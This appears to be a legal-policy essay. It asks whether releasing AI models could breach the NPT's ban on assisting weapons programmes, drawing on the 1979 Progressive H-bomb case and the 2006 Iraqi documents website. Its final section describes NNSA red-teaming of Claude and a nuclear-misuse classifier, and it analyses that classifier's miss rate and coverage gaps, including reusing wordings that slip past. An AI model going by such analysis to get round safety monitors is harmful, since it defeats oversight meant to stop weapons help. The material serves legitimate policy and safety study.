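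Defenders of the agreement could also point to Article III, since the imported fuel itself would be under inspection. The drafters knew that some countries would stay outside the treaty and keep uninspected facilities, but did not ban supplies to those countries. The argument is strong but incomplete, because meeting the conditions of Article III does not excuse a state from Article I. It is also hard to reconcile with the treaty members' 1995 political commitment to require inspection of all of a recipient's nuclear facilities before agreeing to new supplies.

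Congress took the objection seriously. The 2006 law that opened the way for the agreement said that it authorised no cooperation that would assist India "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. It also required the president to report on whether imported uranium had affected the rate at which India produced them. Congress thus treated the effect of freed uranium as a factual question, to be answered with figures from India's mines and reactors.

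That seems the right approach, but it needs a limit, because almost any useful trade frees resources. Grain exports free money, and an AI model that writes software for a country's electricity company may free engineers to work on warheads. If all of this counted as assistance, Article I would forbid most trade with India and Pakistan, and no government has ever acted as if it did.

A more workable rule would count freed resources as assistance only when the supply relieves the programme's shortage of something specific to weapons work. Uranium could meet this condition, depending on who was right about India's mines, but engineers' time saved on ordinary software almost never could. If an AI model answered a weapons engineer's design questions, that help would be as direct as supplying the magnets, so the question of freed resources would not arise.

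Russia's work in Iran raised the same issue in a milder form. In 1995 Russia agreed to complete a power reactor at Bushehr under international inspection, and it could rely on Article IV, which protects peaceful nuclear energy. In its answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the State Department argued that any cooperation with Iran, even with "no direct weapons applications", would materially enhance the country's nuclear capabilities. The United States used this as a reason for suppliers to stay away, but did not claim that an inspected reactor was a breach. In the same answers, the State Department said it did not believe China "would knowingly assist Iran" to acquire nuclear weapons.

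### Any contribution, a knowing one or a deliberate one

The arguments over Pakistan, India and Iran rest on different ideas of what "assist" means.

On the strict reading, a state breaks its promise whenever its conduct contributes to a weapons programme, whatever it knew or wanted. The words "in any way" and the absence of any reference to knowledge support this reading. International law has no general rule that a state must be at fault before it is responsible, so whether fault is required depends on the particular promise. The American argument in 1996 about the "spirit" of the treaty came close to the strict reading. Under the strict reading, the sale of the magnets was a breach if the company's conduct counted as China's, even if nobody in Beijing knew about it.

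The strict reading is difficult to reconcile with Article IV, because governments cannot carry out the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology and information if they are liable for every use that a recipient secretly makes of it. A state university that taught reactor physics to a foreign student would put its government in breach if the student later joined a bomb programme. The strict reading also gives governments less reason to take care, because they get no credit for doing so.

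At the other extreme, the purpose-based reading requires that the state meant to help. The argument for it is that "assist" appears beside "encourage" and "induce", which both describe trying to bring something about. The American test of wilfulness resembles this reading, although officials applied it mainly by asking what Beijing knew. A purpose requirement would protect cynical suppliers as well as honest ones. A government that sold centrifuge parts to a known weapons laboratory could say that it only wanted the money, and on this reading it would have kept its promise. That is hard to reconcile with the words "in any way", and with a treaty meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons whatever a supplier's motives.

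The knowledge-based reading avoids both results. A state assists if it acts while knowing that its conduct will, in the ordinary course of events, help a non-nuclear-weapon state towards a nuclear weapon. This covers the seller of centrifuge parts but not the physics department. It seems the best reading of Article I, mainly because it gives effect to Article IV without excusing a supplier who knows what the customer is building. However, the text does not require this reading, and no group of treaty members has formally adopted it.

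What counts as knowledge is also open to argument. A government that has read an intelligence report about the customer has knowledge. A tribunal would probably also infer knowledge if a government told its agencies not to look, since deliberate blindness should not leave it better off than a government that looked. The case of a government that merely should have known is less clear. Carelessness alone is probably not enough, because Egypt raised assistance through negligence in 1966 and the drafters added nothing to cover it.

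The International Court of Justice drew a similar line in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that complicity required the helper at least to know of the killers' genocidal intent. The duty to prevent genocide arose earlier, once a state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Because the Genocide Convention expressly requires states to prevent genocide, the court could hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre without finding it complicit. Article I prohibits assistance but contains no express duty to prevent proliferation.

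If a foreign weapons laboratory secretly used an AI model, the model's home state might be liable on the strict reading, provided the release counted as the state's act. On the knowledge-based reading, the state would not be liable unless officials knew more than the general risk of misuse, for example from a warning about a specific weapons programme.

### Article 16 and the later weapons treaties

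Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility sets out a general rule of international law on complicity between states. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. The Commission's commentary adds that the state must have given the aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether this requires purpose as well as knowledge. Under the commentary, the aid need not have been essential to the act, but it must have contributed significantly.

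Article 16 would have had little effect in the cases above. India and Pakistan never promised not to build nuclear weapons, so building them was not a wrongful act under the NPT that anyone could aid. Iran did make that promise, but the NPT does not forbid Russia, a nuclear-weapon state, to manufacture nuclear weapons, so the second condition fails. Article I fills this gap by forbidding the help directly, whether or not the recipient has broken any rule. Article 16 can therefore guide the reading of "assist" only by analogy, because importing all its conditions would defeat most of Article I's purpose.

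Later weapons treaties borrowed Article I's verbs and changed what surrounds them.

| Treaty | Whom a party must not help | What the help must concern | Separate duty to restrain private persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Making or acquiring biological weapons, or equipment and means of delivery for them | Yes, in Article IV |
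| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Anyone | Any activity the convention forbids to its parties | Yes, in Article VII |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids to its parties | Yes, in Article 5 |

The last column counts against reading Article I to cover a government that merely failed to restrain a company. When negotiators of the later treaties wanted that result, they wrote a separate article. The biological convention came only four years after the NPT, and the same two superpowers were behind it.

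Members of the biological convention have also agreed, at their review conferences, that states should authorise relevant transfers only when the intended use is one the convention allows. A supplier therefore has to ask what the customer wants the goods for, and a government that never asks is already falling short of what was agreed. NPT members have made no similar agreement for Article I.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor gives the most detailed version of a knowledge-based test for the 2017 treaty. Assistance needs a causal link to the forbidden activity, a significant contribution to it, and knowledge that the conduct would assist it in the ordinary course of events. The activity must also be under way or close in time, and cannot be "only a theoretical possibility". Expert information or an omission can qualify. The Monitor is an outside watchdog whose reading binds no government, but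 its test shows that even committed opponents of nuclear weapons do not count every contribution as assistance.

The timing condition in the Monitor's test would matter for downloadable models. If a company published a model's weights this year and a country began a weapons programme a decade later, the release would probably be too remote to count as assistance, even if the programme's engineers used that model every day.

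### What treaty members have said about AI

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years and adopt its final document by consensus. In 2022, some members called for the nuclear-weapon states to hold regular talks on emerging technologies. AI came up more often in the meetings that followed, but Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, found those discussions "vague and overarching". Alvira expected resistance on sensitive subjects such as AI in nuclear command and control, and suggested starting with a less contentious one, the use of AI to help international inspectors. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticised the wider debate for being "fixated on the escalation risks" of new technology and overlooking its benefits.

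Article I's assistance clause is relevant to AI when a foreign weapons programme uses a model to solve its engineering problems. No government appears to have formally raised this possibility as a question under Article I. The use of AI in nuclear command or by inspectors has little to do with the article. A system that helps the United States decide whether to launch a missile does not help another state acquire one, and a tool for inspectors works against secret programmes.

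The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that negotiators had by then removed every reference to AI. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Today, 2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

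AI-assisted proliferation got more attention a few weeks earlier, at a meeting with no treaty status. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought more than 100 experts from governments, national laboratories, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California. Shaw and colleagues, who helped organise the meeting, thought that AI might eventually do more for technically advanced states stuck on particular steps than for the terrorists building a "bomb in a cave" imagined in much public discussion. They also thought that purpose-built AI might help nuclear-armed states design more sophisticated warheads. Both kinds of recipient matter under Article I, because its assistance clause also covers help to the four nuclear-armed states outside the recognised five.

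*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the seven principles that the meeting's secretariat published in June. The third is that AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation. Under the fourth, which is the most relevant to a model release, developers should assess new capabilities "before their release", consider how these might "lower practical barriers to weapons use or proliferation", and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The sixth calls for international cooperation in line with the NPT, and for combining limits on access to dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting weapons.

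The principles cannot alter Article I. Five scholars acting as a conference secretariat adopted them. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and some states support a continuing process, but this does not mean they accept the text. A second meeting is due in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner. The fourth principle is only advice for now, but it could help define reasonable care before a release if governments eventually took it up.

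Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies usually become aware of serious risks long before governments can respond. On the knowledge-based reading, if a company's knowledge does not count as the state's, a government could avoid breaching Article I by being slow to learn of those risks. A duty to report test results to the government would reduce that advantage and make a later plea of ignorance much harder to believe.

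### How little the silence proves

A defender of free release might argue that governments have watched companies publish powerful models for years, have discussed AI at NPT meetings, and have never called a release a breach. On this argument, their silence shows that they do not think Article I applies.

The AI language deleted from the 2026 draft does little to support this argument. Later practice counts only where it shows agreement, and the draft failed. Because adoption requires consensus, a single delegation can block a text. Negotiators may also have dropped AI because they disagreed about command and control, or because they were cutting everything that was not essential. None of these reasons would show what they thought about downloadable models and foreign weapons programmes.

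The circumstances also did not call for a reaction, and silence can count as acceptance only when they do. A government would be expected to protest if it learned that a foreign weapons programme was getting real help from a particular model and that the model's home state knew. No such case has become public, and one may not have happened, so the silence is weak evidence.

The older cases also show that governments keep quiet about Article I for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Washington stopped short of accusing China in 1996 while negotiating with it over the magnets and threatening trade sanctions in a separate dispute about pirated software. Nuclear-weapon states seldom openly accuse each other of assisting proliferation. In its report on arms control agreements, the U.S. State Department (2023) reviewed NPT compliance under country headings for Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Syria,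 with none for a nuclear-weapon state.

The long dispute over American nuclear weapons in Europe shows that even open argument may not settle how Article I applies, so a few years of vague discussion about AI can hardly have done so.

Governments that stay silent can still suffer politically for it. When Russia announced in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, President Putin defended the move by saying that the United States had been "doing this for decades" with its allies, in remarks that Hood quotes. A government that let its companies release models without restriction, and later objected when a rival's model turned up in a foreign weapons laboratory, could expect a similar answer.

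## The 1979 H-bomb article and the Iraqi documents posted online in 2006

Two American episodes come closer to the release of an AI model than shipping magnets or uranium to a particular customer does, because they involved only information, open to anyone to read. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. In 2006 the government itself put captured Iraqi papers about nuclear weapons on a public website, and closed the site only after a newspaper asked about them.

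### An outsider's article

The editors of The Progressive, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons did more to keep Americans ignorant than to hold back other countries. In 1978 they commissioned an article from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force captain who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. Morland spent six months reading, questioning officials and visiting weapons plants and museums, then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works to show that the most famous secret of all was easy to find out. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) gives a detailed history of the dispute that followed. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues were physicists from a government laboratory who took the magazine's side in court, so the book is well informed and partisan.

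In late February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. The department answered that a significant part of the text was Restricted Data, which American law treats as secret from the moment it is created, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March. The first judge withdrew, and the case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. He granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

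The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The defendants argued that any diligent reader could find what Morland had found. The government replied that some of his material was not public, and that the danger lay in setting out concepts that nobody had published "in conjunction with one another".

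Warren accepted both points. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature. He thought that even where the facts were public, Morland had added something by picking out the relevant information and asking the right questions. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Millions of people could see the photograph, but very few could have worked that out from it.

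The judge thought that even with Morland's article, a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists, and he wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team studying chain reactions had left an elementary idea out of its equation, and that physicists took about a year to notice. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, more than a quarter of a century after the first American test. Warren reasoned that the time a country saved might by itself matter a great deal.

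He also relied on what he called the disparity of risk. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, whereas a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This argument can justify almost any restriction if the feared harm is large enough, and it does not show that the harm is likely. The useful part of the opinion for Article I is its discussion of time, in which he treated the article as real help to a weapons programme even though it contained no complete design and no country could use it without years of further work.

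### Days or years

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and veteran of the wartime bomb project, thought that publishing the article would "substantially hasten" the work of countries that did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. According to one government affidavit, the countries that already had one had taken between two and nine years to develop it after their first fission explosion. Jack Rosengren, another government expert, described the open literature as a "vast collection of good and bad ideas and hints", and thought that extracting a practical design from it would take extraordinary inventiveness.

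Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, said for the defence that the article would help a foreign design group "only by a few days", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979). His colleague Ray Kidder, who had held extensive responsibility for designing such weapons, said that the details nobody could deduce from public sources were not important enough to affect national security. Other defence witnesses thought a competent physicist could work out the rest from a diagram in an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. DeVolpi and colleagues add that Morland's article contained technical errors and none of the measurements a designer would need. They estimate that a country starting from it would still have to spend billions of dollars on development.

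The two sides disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind. DeWitt was thinking of a competent design group already at work, which might well find the basic idea within days. Warren was thinking of a country that might spend years on the wrong idea first. Hindsight also affected both sides. Experts who already knew the answer could hardly judge how obvious it was, and the defence physicists said the same of officials who worked with classified documents every day.

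The first American injunction against publishing weapons information rested on an estimate of uplift that nobody tried to test by experiment. Warren turned down a proposal for a panel of expert witnesses, reasoning that it would only add more opinions. The Federation, a group founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, then proposed mediation, which the government accepted and the magazine refused. The Federation also urged the court to put the opposing scientists in a room with blackboards and have them write down where they agreed. It argued that the government would presumably drop its case if the defence was right that only days were at stake.

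The government also weakened its own position by going to court, because its witnesses swore in public affidavits that Morland's description was essentially correct. DeVolpi and colleagues protested in a letter to Senator John Glenn that neither they nor anyone else could have established this from public sources. They thought the article had almost no value to a foreign government without official verification, because a reader could not have told Morland's good guesses from his bad ones. The Department of Energy responded by classifying the letter.

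### What the court papers said about the treaty

The government's witnesses included Charles Van Doren, an assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (2008) records that he had worked on the NPT at the agency. In May 1979 the magazine printed extracts from the affidavits under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. In them Van Doren warns of a result that "would be contrary to the non-proliferation policy of the United States", including the policy adopted in the treaty.

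He called it a policy, although the treaty also contains legal promises. The extracts include no claim that Article I obliged the United States to stop publication. Warren's opinion and findings do not mention the treaty and rest on the Atomic Energy Act and the constitutional rules about restraining the press.

The government may have had other reasons not to invoke Article I. Under the Act, it had to show only that disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so it could win without the treaty. Invoking Article I would also have been unwise, because the government would have had to tell a court that a private magazine could put the United States in breach, and another country could have quoted that statement against it once the article appeared. Van Doren's choice of words is therefore only slight evidence that his agency saw no legal duty to censor private authors.

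The case is a bigger problem for the American delegation's 1968 assurance to Egypt that the government controlled work on nuclear weapons. That assurance was already doubtful by 1979, long before anyone had trained a language model, because a writer with no security clearance had produced an account that the government considered a danger to the world, mostly by reading and asking questions.

### How the case ended

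The injunction lasted about half a year. Researchers for the defence learned that the government had mistakenly declassified a 1956 weapons report containing some of the same information. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own H-bomb contest as a hobby, worked out a design and described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, he had not seen Morland's article. The Department of Energy classified the letter and obtained an order against a student newspaper in California, but a small newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case, and the magazine was free to publish. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

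Hansen's letter supports the defence's claim that outsiders could work out the idea. It does not prove that they would have done so without the lawsuit, from which the public learned that there was something to find and that an amateur had found it.

The government withdrew after the appeal judges had heard argument but before they ruled, so the born-secret doctrine survived. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress nuclear information that a private person has worked out alone. Warren's opinion is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

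### From a magazine to a model

Zhang and Henderson use the case in *AI “Born Secret”?* to argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already govern AI models. If a model's answer contains Restricted Data, they write, the developer may well be communicating it, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. They apply the same reasoning to open-weight models. If users can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the model might be born secret from the moment training encoded the information, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be. A developer that hosts its model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

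The argument about outputs is sound as far as the statute goes. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counted as communicating, and a company whose server sends an answer to a customer is doing something similar. The company has not read the answer in advance, which affects what it had reason to believe, but it has still sent it. Warren also worried about synthesis. A model that sorts relevant facts from irrelevant ones supplies the skill he thought Morland had added, even to a reader who has none of it.

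The argument about weights is much less secure. A model that has memorised a secret passage does hold data about weapon design, much as a compressed file does, even if nobody can read it by looking at the numbers. But a model might instead have learned enough physics to work out the passage when a user asks, and until then the passage does not exist anywhere. It's hard to see why the ability to derive a secret should be "data", and Warren did not suggest that the government could classify G. I. Taylor's ability to do so. Zhang and Henderson seem to recognise the difficulty, since they leave open when the synthesis of information by an AI research system "becomes 'born classified'".

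Their suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret also helps less than it seems to. In 1979 officials could identify the lines they wanted deleted and leave the rest of the article alone. A language model usually stores what it has learned across many parameters that also serve other purposes, so the government would probably have to restrict the whole model or none of it. Restricting an entire general-purpose model would be far harder to defend in court than deleting a few technical passages.

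Zhang and Henderson also argue that Warren assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" in the harm once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They infer that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that has publicly warned about the nuclear risks of advanced models. The court's findings support this less than they suppose. Warren said little about what the editors believed, but he recorded that officials had telephoned them on 1 March and visited them the next day to explain that publication would help foreign nations. A developer that received such a warning about its own model would be in a similar position, but one that had only said in public that future models might become dangerous would have a much better defence.

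Suppressing a model after its release would also repeat the government's mistake with the affidavits. If a court declared one set of published weights born secret, it would show foreign weapons programmes which model to download. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and evaluate models before release. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets for an average user.

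None of this would make a release a breach of Article I, since American secrecy law and the treaty apply different tests. But if Zhang and Henderson are right, the American government could seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. If it knowingly let a model help a foreign programme, it could not then easily say that it had no legal power to intervene.

### The captured Iraqi papers

After the invasion of March 2003, American forces seized 48,000 boxes of documents in Iraq. Some Republicans in Congress believed the boxes might contain proof of recent weapons programmes, which search teams had failed to find, and wanted the public to help look. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, resisted. President Bush approved a website for the documents after members of Congress proposed a law to force their release, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the USAF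 Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal, Issue No. 538* (2006). The site opened in March 2006 with a notice that the government had not determined whether the documents were authentic or accurate.

Officials reviewed papers before posting them. One described the process to Congress as "triage", with a policy of leaning towards release wherever possible. But the reviewers were apparently not nuclear specialists. An official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, said that as far as he knew his agency had reviewed none of the nuclear papers. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal, Issue No. 539* (2006) includes his remark and reprints an earlier warning from David Kay, who had led the search for weapons in Iraq and had opposed a similar release in 2003 because of what the papers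 contained.

The warnings in 2006 came in this order:

- In April, UN weapons inspectors objected to a paper about chemical weapons, and the government removed it.
- In September the site began to post accounts of Iraq's nuclear programme from before the 1991 Gulf War. About a dozen of these worried weapons experts.
- In October, scientists at Livermore complained to the National Nuclear Security Administration. Its managers told their counterparts in Negroponte's office, which took down two papers. A senior official said that the objections "stayed at the midlevels".
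- In the last week of October, according to European diplomats, the head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency, Olli Heinonen, raised the matter with the American ambassador to the agency, Gregory Schulte.
- On 2 November the New York Times asked about the complaints, and the government closed the site that night.

Schulte's spokesman denied that Heinonen had complained to the ambassador. He told the Associated Press that Schulte "did not receive any protest or expression of concern from the IAEA", in a report circulated as *White House Shuts Nuke Secrets Web Site* (2006). The agency declined to comment, and one of the diplomats then wondered whether Heinonen had gone ahead with the complaint. The claim that he did rests on anonymous diplomats, and nobody has publicly settled who was right.

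Experts also disagreed about the papers' value. A European diplomat called them "a cookbook". An American intelligence official said that they showed where the Iraqis had failed and how to get around the failures. This is very close to Warren's worry about blind alleys. The official thought the papers might help Iran or another country with a serious programme, though probably not terrorists, and compared them to a road map that is useful "only if you already have a car". Ray Kidder thought that some of the contents would help countries seeking the bomb and should have stayed secret. His opinion deserves some weight because he had defended The Progressive in 1979 and had been willing to tell a court that the H-bomb article was harmless.

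Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists searched the site two weeks before it closed and was "not very impressed" by what he found. *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, in the Federation's newsletter Secrecy News, argued that the basics of the bomb had long been public and that journalists had been announcing for decades that its secret was out. That is a fair warning about headlines, but it does not answer Livermore's scientists, who complained even though they knew what was already public.

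### What the Security Council had withheld in 2002

Some of the nuclear papers on the site were apparently identical to papers in the declaration Iraq had given the United Nations in December 2002, shortly before the invasion. UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it* (2002) reports that Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said the Security Council's members had discussed the risk that publishing parts of the declaration would help proliferation. He said they had to "make sure that they respect the conventions", including the NPT.

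The Council first agreed that all its members would wait for an edited text. Washington then persuaded the other permanent members to insist that the five of them, who are also the five nuclear-weapon states, receive complete copies immediately. Preston (2002), in *US Is First to Get a Copy of*, reports the American argument that the five had nothing to learn about bombs from the declaration. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said the only aim was to ensure respect for "nonproliferation treaties". The ten elected members had to wait for the edited version, which infuriated Syria. Ireland, which sponsored the 1961 resolution against passing on such information, was also one of the ten.

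According to the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, the agency removed information about weapons technology and sensitive production equipment, and anything that would serve as a "shopping list" or a buyer's guide. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, defended these arrangements in New York. Less than four years later, his office ran the website that published some of the same material unedited.

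This is some of the best evidence that governments think the NPT covers information. All five nuclear-weapon states went along with withholding papers from non-nuclear-weapon states, and some of those involved gave the treaty as the reason. But it does not amount to an agreed interpretation of Article I, because nobody is on record as citing the article by number and the five had other motives. The declaration was also expected to name the countries that had supplied Iraq, and Washington wanted to study the text before anyone else could comment on it.

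In 2006, by contrast, none of the reports from the week the site closed describes a government accusing the United States of breaching Article I, and no such accusation appears to have followed. Democrats in Congress complained of a security breach, and Cornwell (2006), in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website*, remarked on the irony that Washington might have helped the proliferation it was trying to prevent. The site was gone before most governments had heard of the problem. An accuser would also have had to name a country that had used the papers, and naming one would have drawn attention to them.

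### The five questions

| Question | The H-bomb article, 1979 | The Iraqi papers, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | A private author's and publisher's | The state's own |
| Was it help? | Disputed, with estimates from hours to years | Probably some, for a country with a serious programme |
| Did it reach a non-nuclear-weapon state? | Open to all of them once published | Open to all of them while the site was up |
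| Did it serve making or acquiring a weapon? | No known use | No known use |
| What did the state know? | The contents, and it predicted the danger | The general risk, and from October some specific warnings |

The article was not an act of the American state under any of the rules of attribution. The government had neither ordered nor adopted it, and had spent six months trying to suppress it. Its decision to give up does not change this, because by then a newspaper had published the essentials and further censorship would have protected very little. The drafters left a duty to prevent private help out of Article I. If they had included one, the United States could not have relied on its constitutional protection of the press to avoid it, since a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

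In the same case, government employees declassified the weapons report by mistake, and government witnesses confirmed in affidavits that Morland was right. Both were acts of the state, so they would be a stronger basis for alleging a breach in 1979 than the magazine's article. But the declassification was an accident, and the affidavits were an attempt to prevent proliferation. Either could be a breach only under the strict reading of "assist", which counts any contribution whatever the state knew, and only if some country had used the information.

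The website is easy to attribute to the state because Negroponte's office was an organ of the state. The knowledge came from Iraqi scientists, but Article I forbids a state from passing on help from any source. The office also did not need to address the documents to anyone in particular. A government that gives a document to the whole world has given it to each non-nuclear-weapon state, and "in any way" is wide enough to include publication. Closing the site could not recall the copies that visitors had saved. An open-weight model also reaches its users through publication.

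The lack of a known user is a more serious obstacle. The papers could assist a country to manufacture weapons only if they contributed to its efforts, and there is no public evidence that they did. North Korea was one possible user. It counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state and carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, while the papers were online. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency were more worried about Iran, but American intelligence concluded a year later that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. If that was correct, there may have been no Iranian design programme for the papers to help at the time.

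In March the government knew only that it was publishing unread documents "at some risk", as the former White House chief of staff Andrew Card later described Negroponte's warning. That looks more like carelessness than knowing assistance. After Livermore's complaint, federal officials knew that specific papers were dangerous, and they removed two of them. The legal difficulty concerns the others, which stayed up until 2 November. If Heinonen did warn the ambassador about those, the United States left them online for several days after being warned that they might help a weapons programme. If he did not, it could say that it had acted on the only expert warning it had received about nuclear papers.

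The United States could also have argued that the warning never reached senior officials, which was much the same excuse it had accepted from China over the magnets ten years earlier.

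## Claude and the US nuclear agency's tests of a hosted model

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US nuclear weapons agency, apparently saw none of Iraq's nuclear papers before the US government put them online in 2006. The agency got involved at an earlier stage with AI. In April 2024, its specialists began testing Claude, a family of hosted models from the American company Anthropic, to find out whether people could use it to develop nuclear weapons.

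### Tests with secret results

The specialists used red-teaming, in which experts play hostile users and try to make a system misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment.

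Claude 3 Sonnet had been on sale since March 2024, so the first tests came too late to affect the decision to release it. Testing a hosted model after release is still useful, because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model.

Anthropic and the agency needed each other for these tests. Anthropic could ask Claude about weapon design but lacked the classified knowledge to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The agency had that knowledge but could not freely share it.

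Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because the subject was sensitive. One likely reason is that a list of the questions Claude answered correctly would confirm those answers, just as government witnesses in the 1979 H-bomb case publicly confirmed that Howard Morland's description was essentially right. A foreign weapons programme would learn even from a one-line verdict whether the model was worth using.

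The secrecy also applied to Anthropic. Its published *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a long series of biological tests. Anthropic left nuclear testing to the NNSA, which gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. The American government therefore probably knew more than Anthropic about how Claude could help a bomb programme.

### The classifier

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to work on detecting misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations into categories.

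The NNSA first used its red-teaming to list indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier. Anthropic then created harmful and harmless test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the cycle.

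There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic invented them based on examples the NNSA supplied, because it did not want to share its users' conversations with the agency, which did not want to reveal secrets.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It therefore labelled 5.2% of the harmful prompts harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described this error as harmless conversations being labelled harmful, but later corrected the description.

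These percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of its harmful part, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, with 11 or 12 of the harmful ones missed.

At that rate the classifier would miss 52 of every 1,000 harmful conversations. But this estimate is based on only a dozen errors, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 90, even if real users wrote exactly like the people who invented the prompts.

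### What 300 invented prompts cannot show

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test used only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those prompts.

Harmful conversations are also far rarer in real use than in the test. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000, and someone would then have to find the 95 among them.

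Anthropic ran into a mild version of this problem when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. In another case the classifier caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That result is encouraging, but the red-teamers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, which are presumably among the easiest to catch.

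If a user tried 20 harmful conversations and each had an independent 5.2% chance of being missed, at least one would pass about two times in three. But the chance that all 20 would pass is practically zero, so the host would almost certainly get a warning about that account. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a user who found a wording that worked would use it again. Still, the example shows why being able to connect conversations to an account matters more than the score on a single prompt.

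When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was testing it on only "a percentage of Claude traffic". If the share was a tenth, the classifier would have checked only a tenth of the harmful conversations, so it would have caught less than 10% of the total. Flagging a conversation also doesn't prevent it, since the user may already have the answer when somebody reviews the flag.

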